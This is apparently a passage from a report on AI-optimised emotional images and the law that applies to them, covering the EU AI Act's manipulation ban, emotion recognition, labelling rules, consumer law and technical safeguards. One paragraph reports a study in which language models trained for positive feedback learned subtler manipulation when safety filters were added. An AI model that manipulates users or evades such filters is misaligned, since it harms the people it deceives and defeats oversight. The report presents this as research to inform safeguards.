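Companies do pass data on for new purposes. PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) reports on a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. People had put those photographs on a dating site to meet someone. In the settlement, the companies agreed not to misrepresent how they collect or share data. OkCupid said that the case doesn't reflect how it operates today and that it has strengthened its privacy protections. Those changes may reassure new users, but they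 don't help the people whose photographs the firm had already received.

One product can combine several of these uses. The digital rights group EFF describes Tinder's Photo Selector, which uses a selfie and facial recognition to find the user in the pictures on their phone. It then suggests profile photographs based on Tinder's "learnings" about what makes a good one. Those learnings probably come from how people swipe, in which case everyone who swiped helped train a predictor of attraction. The software also has to distinguish the user's face from those of friends in the same pictures, who may never have used Tinder.

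Tinder handles consent better in another feature. According to eWeek's *Tinder’s Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches*, users can choose to let the app scan their private photographs for signs of their interests and personality. They can then see what it has inferred and delete anything they don't want it to use for recommendations. Tinder announced this in the same update as Photo Enhance, which alters users' public photographs without asking them first.

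A calming filter that measured its user would also need to let the user view and delete such inferences. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that future versions could continuously assess a user's state and adjust the strength of the edits. The filter could then build up a record of which pictures stir that user most, and a company that wanted longer visits could use the record to show more pictures like those. Before switching the filter on, the user should know who will hold this record, what else they may do with it and when they will delete it.

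## Law, labels and technical safeguards

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to banning manipulative pictures. But it applies only where significant harm is likely, and most optimised pictures probably don't cause that much. Other laws deal with labels, unfair selling and the design of feeds. Few of them depend on the reaction a company was trying to cause, so useful safeguards may require examining the optimisation itself.

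### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025 to anyone who sells, supplies or professionally uses an AI system in the EU. In the official text, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes online, it has four main conditions:

- *Technique*: the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
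- *Distorted behaviour*: the technique aims to change people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- *Impaired decision*: it does this by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- *Significant harm*: the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A practice is illegal only if it meets all four conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) are the main guide to what these mean, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides how to interpret the conditions.

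Subliminal techniques include images too brief or subtle to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that uses background images to increase anxiety and distress. People may notice such an influence and still be unable to resist it. No one has to intend the influence, because a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. The ban is therefore broader than philosophical accounts that require manipulation to be hidden or intended.

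The influence must be substantial, however. The smallest changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested might count as subliminal, but they barely moved people's choices.

Consent can also make a technique lawful. The European Commission accepts subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the patient explicitly agrees and the treatment follows medical law and standards. Exposure therapy with optimised pictures could easily meet these requirements because the patient sees the pictures and knows their purpose.

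### The alarm advert and the wasp feed

The verdicts below apply the Commission's guidelines to two earlier cases: the company that tunes an alarm advert to frighten people in a safe district, and the feed that learns to show wasps to someone with a phobia.

| Condition | Alarm advert | Wasp feed |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met, because the company chose the picture to raise anxiety | Possibly met, even if nobody intended it |
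| Distorted behaviour | Met only if the advert substantially changes what people buy | Met if the user stays much longer because of the wasps |
| Impaired decision | Arguable, since viewers know it is an advert | Arguable, since the user doesn't know why wasps keep appearing |
| Significant harm | Very unlikely | Possible, if the distress is severe or lasting |

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the alarm costs €300 and 10,000 people buy one they don't need. Together they lose €3 million, and the European Commission counts the number of people affected as a reason to consider harm significant. But it always requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant, and for most people a wasted €300 is neither. This is a serious gap, because optimised advertising typically has small effects on very many people.

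The conditions on behaviour and decisions are easier to meet than the weak evidence on optimised pictures might suggest, because authorities only have to show that the technique is likely to change behaviour or capable of doing so, not that it already has. They usually consider an average member of the targeted group. This standard comes from consumer law and doesn't require a certain percentage of people to be affected. Still, the company could point out that even JD.com's successful generator changed the behaviour of only a tiny share of shoppers.

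When manipulation is personalised, the European Commission allows authorities to consider a particular person rather than the average user. The wasp feed should be judged this way, because most users scroll past a wasp without distress. The Commission also recognises that psychological harm can build up over time and lead to physical problems such as insomnia. A user who saw 30 wasps a day for six months and stopped sleeping properly would have a much stronger case than someone who bought an alarm.

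The platform could reply that the effect was incidental and that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The Commission accepts this kind of defence if the provider took suitable precautions, but the defence becomes weak once the platform knows about the pattern. Proving the cause would be harder, because the user may have slept badly for other reasons, and harm from causes outside the system doesn't count.

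Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but not proof that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide. A severe phobia might qualify as a disability if it is a long-term mental impairment that keeps someone from taking full part in society, but an ordinary fear of wasps wouldn't. The ban could apply more easily if the alarm company targeted older people with reduced cognitive capacity and sold them a ruinous contract instead of a €300 alarm.

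No court has yet settled these questions. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported, about a year after the bans took effect, that none had announced any action.

Lawmakers have since added a narrower ban through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It covers systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. This ban is easier to apply because it depends on what an image shows and, for adults, whether the person consented. Authorities don't have to show that the image changed a viewer's behaviour.

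### Reading the viewer or scoring the picture

The Act has separate rules for *emotion recognition*, which it defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and don't have to reveal who the person is. The European Commission counts eye tracking, heartbeats, typing patterns and EEG as biometric data.

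A system that uses viewers' bodily signals to infer how a picture makes them feel therefore seems to fall under the definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give two similar examples. One is a system that tracks players' faces and posture to find out which parts of a game excite or frustrate them. The other is a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the results.

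A predictor that scores only the picture appears to fall outside the definition of emotion recognition, because it receives no biometric data from the viewer. For the same reason, the European Commission excludes software that infers emotion from written text. The same should apply to a photograph of a face if the software predicts the viewer's reaction, since the face belongs to someone else. But software that estimates whether the person in the photograph is happy could count as emotion recognition.

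| What guides the choice of picture | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| A predictor that receives only the picture | Apparently not |
| The viewer's own fear ratings | Apparently not |
| How long the viewer looks before scrolling | Probably not |
| Skin conductance, heart rate or EEG | Yes, if the system uses it to infer emotion |

Viewing time is the least certain case, because biometric data can include behaviour. However, the European Commission's draft excludes social media activity from the related category of biometric categorisation, and time spent on a post seems closer to social media activity than to a bodily signal such as a heartbeat.

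The definition covers skin conductance but leaves out ratings, even though ratings successfully guided Valevicius and colleagues' search for frightening animals and skin conductance did not. That makes sense if the aim is to protect privacy, but then the law should arguably cover viewing time too.

A company might also try to avoid the rules by claiming to measure arousal rather than emotion, since the definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. But the Commission warns against calling an emotion an "attitude" to get around the definition, and would presumably object to this relabelling too if the company used arousal to infer fear or excitement.

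The Act bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings further duties. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Omnibus postponed those duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act doesn't require them to explain why they use it, though data protection law may. Under the Act, the operator of a feed could therefore tell users that it reads their emotions without mentioning that it uses the readings to choose more frightening pictures.

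The same rules could burden a protective tool. A calming filter that read its user's heart rate to decide how strongly to edit pictures would probably count as high-risk, while a feed that inferred the user's fears from viewing time probably wouldn't.

### Which pictures need a label

Article 50 requires *providers*, which supply AI systems, to add a machine-readable mark to generated or substantially altered images. It also requires *deployers*, which use the systems professionally, to visibly disclose *deep fakes*. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful.

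Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this delay didn't apply to the visible disclosure of deep fakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

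The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make it possible to estimate which transparency obligations apply to which pictures.

| Picture | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Real street, made slightly darker | No | No |
| Real street, made so dark that its meaning changes | Yes | Probably, if it looks authentic |
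| Real street with a broken lamp added | Yes | Yes, if it looks authentic |
| Real kettle in a generated kitchen | Probably | No, if the advert doesn't mislead people about the kettle |
| Generated monster on a horror poster | Yes | No |

Standard adjustments to colour and contrast need no mark, even if software chose them from ten thousand combinations because they made the picture look saddest. The charity that adjusts only the light and colour in its photograph of a hungry child may therefore not have to label it. This is open to argument because the European Commission says that editing stops being standard when it materially changes a picture's "meaning, style or intent", and turning a factual photograph into an appeal for pity might change its intent. But the Commission's examples of exempt edits focus on how much the content changes rather than why.

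Gebhardt and colleagues' diffusion editor would often need to mark its output because it can remove people or substantially change their faces. An editor that only applies changes across the whole frame would usually be exempt. Content that people consume immediately, without saving or sharing it, may also be exempt if marking isn't technically feasible and they know AI has altered it. This exemption might cover live filters such as the one Rochi and colleagues built.

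The duties also don't always apply to whoever wanted the reaction. A company that orders an advert from an agency isn't a deployer if it has no control over how the agency uses AI, and neither is a platform that only distributes other people's pictures. So if an advertiser asks an agency for more clicks and a platform shows the most successful result, the agency may be the only one that has to label it.

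Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* points out that Article 50 requires openness about AI but doesn't restrict its uses. The mark shows that a picture is artificial, but not which reaction it was designed to cause. Article 50 also requires no label when a predictor picks the most frightening of a million unedited photographs.

### Consumer and platform law

EU consumer law fits the alarm advert better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise make. The European Commission notes that the directive doesn't require significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if the seller presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions.

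The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is making a materially inaccurate claim about the risk to consumers' personal security if they don't buy the product. The caption "Burglars are targeting your street" would clearly be such a claim if false. It is less clear whether a picture of a broken door with no caption counts as a claim at all. If courts decided it did, the company would have trouble defending the advert in a district with almost no burglaries.

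The wasp feed falls mainly under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Platforms must explain the main factors that determine what they recommend, and the largest ones must offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling. Switching to that feed should stop the wasps, but users are unlikely to switch unless they realise that profiling is the cause. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks from their recommender systems. The Act also bans deceptive interface design and adverts targeted using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health data. A separate EU regulation bans such profiling for online political adverts.

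The Commission plans to go further with a Digital Fairness Act, which would address deceptive design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text, so the Act doesn't create any duties yet.

### The United States and China

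In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980) treats harm almost in the opposite way to the EU guidelines. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, so 10,000 unnecessary alarms might be enough, but emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. The alarm advert is therefore easier to challenge under US law than under the AI Act's manipulation ban, while the wasp feed is harder to challenge. The alarm company could still argue that people can avoid the injury by not buying an alarm,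 but that argument would be weak if the picture had misled them about the risk.

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply more directly to what a feed is designed to do, because they ban companies from using models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe them. Deleting tags may not help the person with the phobia, though, because a neural network can learn to show someone wasps without storing an "afraid of wasps" tag.

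### Do labels change people's reactions?

Labels could make viewers feel less, believe less or share less, and the evidence differs for each. In *Deepfake smiles matter less* (2023), Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at photographs of faces. All the photographs were real, but the participants were told that some were fake. When people thought a photograph was fake, a smile in it seemed less positive and didn't produce the usual early brain responses. Angry faces produced their usual responses whatever the label. If this holds for other pictures, a label would weaken a pleasant advert more than a threatening one. However, the study was small, and judging an expression isn't the same as feeling afraid.

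Norway requires labels on adverts in which a person's body shape, size or skin has been retouched. A review by Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), found that such labels had no overall benefit for how viewers felt about their own bodies. Knowing that a picture is unrealistic doesn't necessarily stop people from comparing themselves with it.

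The best evidence on how AI labels affect belief and sharing comes from text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

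In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policies, which shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average. About 95% of those who were told that an AI or a human wrote the message believed the label. Yet the labels didn't significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

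The difference may be because readers have to trust a headline's source but can judge an argument for themselves. Some pictures also depend on trust. If a campaign uses a photograph of a broken streetlamp as evidence that a street is neglected, a label gives viewers a reason to doubt that evidence. But a label may have little effect on a picture that only creates an uneasy mood, because there is no claim to doubt.

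### Disclosing the objective

A more informative label would state what software had optimised the picture for, for example, "We chose this picture from 10,000 versions because our software predicted it would frighten you most." This would help viewers who might otherwise mistake their fear for evidence about the world. It would also give regulators a statement to check against the company's records.

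A rule requiring companies to disclose what they optimised their pictures for would miss cases in which the company never named an emotion. A system that maximises clicks may learn that frightening pictures get more clicks, and "optimised for clicks" would be a true but unhelpful disclosure. The company would also have to report the reactions its pictures are likely to cause. None of the experiments on optimised pictures has tested whether this kind of disclosure changes how viewers feel.

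### Logging rejected versions

Companies could also keep a record of the versions they rejected, with each version's scores. Suppose an alarm company publishes 20 adverts, each chosen from 100 candidates, and says it selected them only for clarity. If fear played no part, each advert would have a 5% chance of being among the five most frightening of its 100 candidates, and the probability that at least five of the 20 ranked that high would be about 0.3%. An auditor who found five or more such adverts would have good reason to think the company had selected for fear, or for something closely related to it.

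A log also takes little storage. Ten thousand pictures of 200 kilobytes each take up two gigabytes, and a company could often keep only the settings needed to recreate each picture.

Logs work best when software makes many pictures and picks one. A guided diffusion model may produce only a single finished picture, and JD.com's generator was trained to favour clicks before it made any adverts. For such systems, the company would need to log the training reward and the guidance strength instead. A dishonest company could also add hundreds of horrifying candidates that it never meant to use, so that its chosen picture looked mild in comparison. Nobody has tested such logs as a safeguard for emotional images, although developers already keep similar records when they compare versions.

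### Limiting targeting by vulnerability

Regulators or platforms could forbid software from using data about people's fears, health or distress to choose pictures for them. This would stop an advertiser from using a phobia patient's therapy records, but it would do less to restrict the wasp feed, which needs only viewing time. The European Commission recognises a similar problem with data about poverty, for which a postcode can be a close substitute.

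Limiting what people see might work better than limiting data. Suppose most users see one wasp in every 1,000 pictures, but one user sees 40. A platform could investigate, or reduce the number, without knowing whether this user is afraid of wasps. An entomologist who likes pictures of wasps would also see fewer of them, so users should be able to lift the limit for subjects they enjoy.

The nearest test of such protections used text and simulated users. Williams and Carroll trained language models to get positive feedback, and tried adding safety training and having other models filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. A platform that penalised pictures of wasps could similarly end up showing pictures of hornets instead, so it would need to check users' reactions as well as the subjects of the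 pictures.

### Auditing with independent predictors

An auditor could run a campaign's pictures through a fear predictor that the company had no part in building. Single scores are unreliable, but averages over many pictures can reveal a small difference. If fear scores typically vary by 15 points, comparing 400 pictures from one alarm company with 400 from its competitors gives a standard error of

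15 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.06

so a difference of three points would stand out clearly.

The audit would show that the pictures are unusually frightening according to the predictor, but not that the fear is unwarranted. A campaign about a real flood risk might get the same result. The auditor should use a predictor trained on different pictures from the company's predictor, and show people a sample of the audited pictures. Audits based on average reactions would miss pictures that frighten only their intended viewer.

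Companies that know which predictor the auditor uses could search for pictures that score high on their own fear predictor and low on the auditor's. Auditors could make this harder by keeping their predictors secret and changing them regularly.

Scoring pictures with an independent predictor can expose exaggerated claims of emotional impact, though researchers have not tested this on real campaigns. When Xia and colleagues used a classifier trained on different data, MUSE lost most of its apparent advantage. An independent predictor may be worse at detecting a real effect that a company wants to hide, as the one used to evaluate CogBlender missed much of the difference that people saw between calm and exciting pictures.

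### Calming filters controlled by the user

A filter on the viewer's own device doesn't require cooperation from advertisers or platforms, and it can treat every picture the same way, whoever made it. It is also the only one of these safeguards that researchers have tested directly for its effect on people's feelings. Gebhardt and colleagues' diffusion editor and Rochi and colleagues' faster filter both calmed people about as much as turning the pictures grey did.

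Those tests used ordinary photographs, not pictures that software had optimised to frighten people. The filter might make an optimised picture less frightening more easily, because it could undo some of the changes that made it frightening. It might have more difficulty if the fear came from the picture's subject, because it only adjusts the whole frame and can't change what the picture shows.

An advertiser could also add a copy of the filter to its own search and keep only pictures that still scored as frightening after filtering. Letting viewers adjust the filter would make this harder, because the advertiser wouldn't know each viewer's settings.

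Filters can also remove useful fear. Someone who has muted every alarming picture may underestimate the danger when a photograph shows floodwater in the next street. Users should be able to see the original with one tap and to exempt sources they rely on for warnings. Even a perfect calming filter would not remove false information, such as a broken streetlamp that a campaign had added to a photograph.
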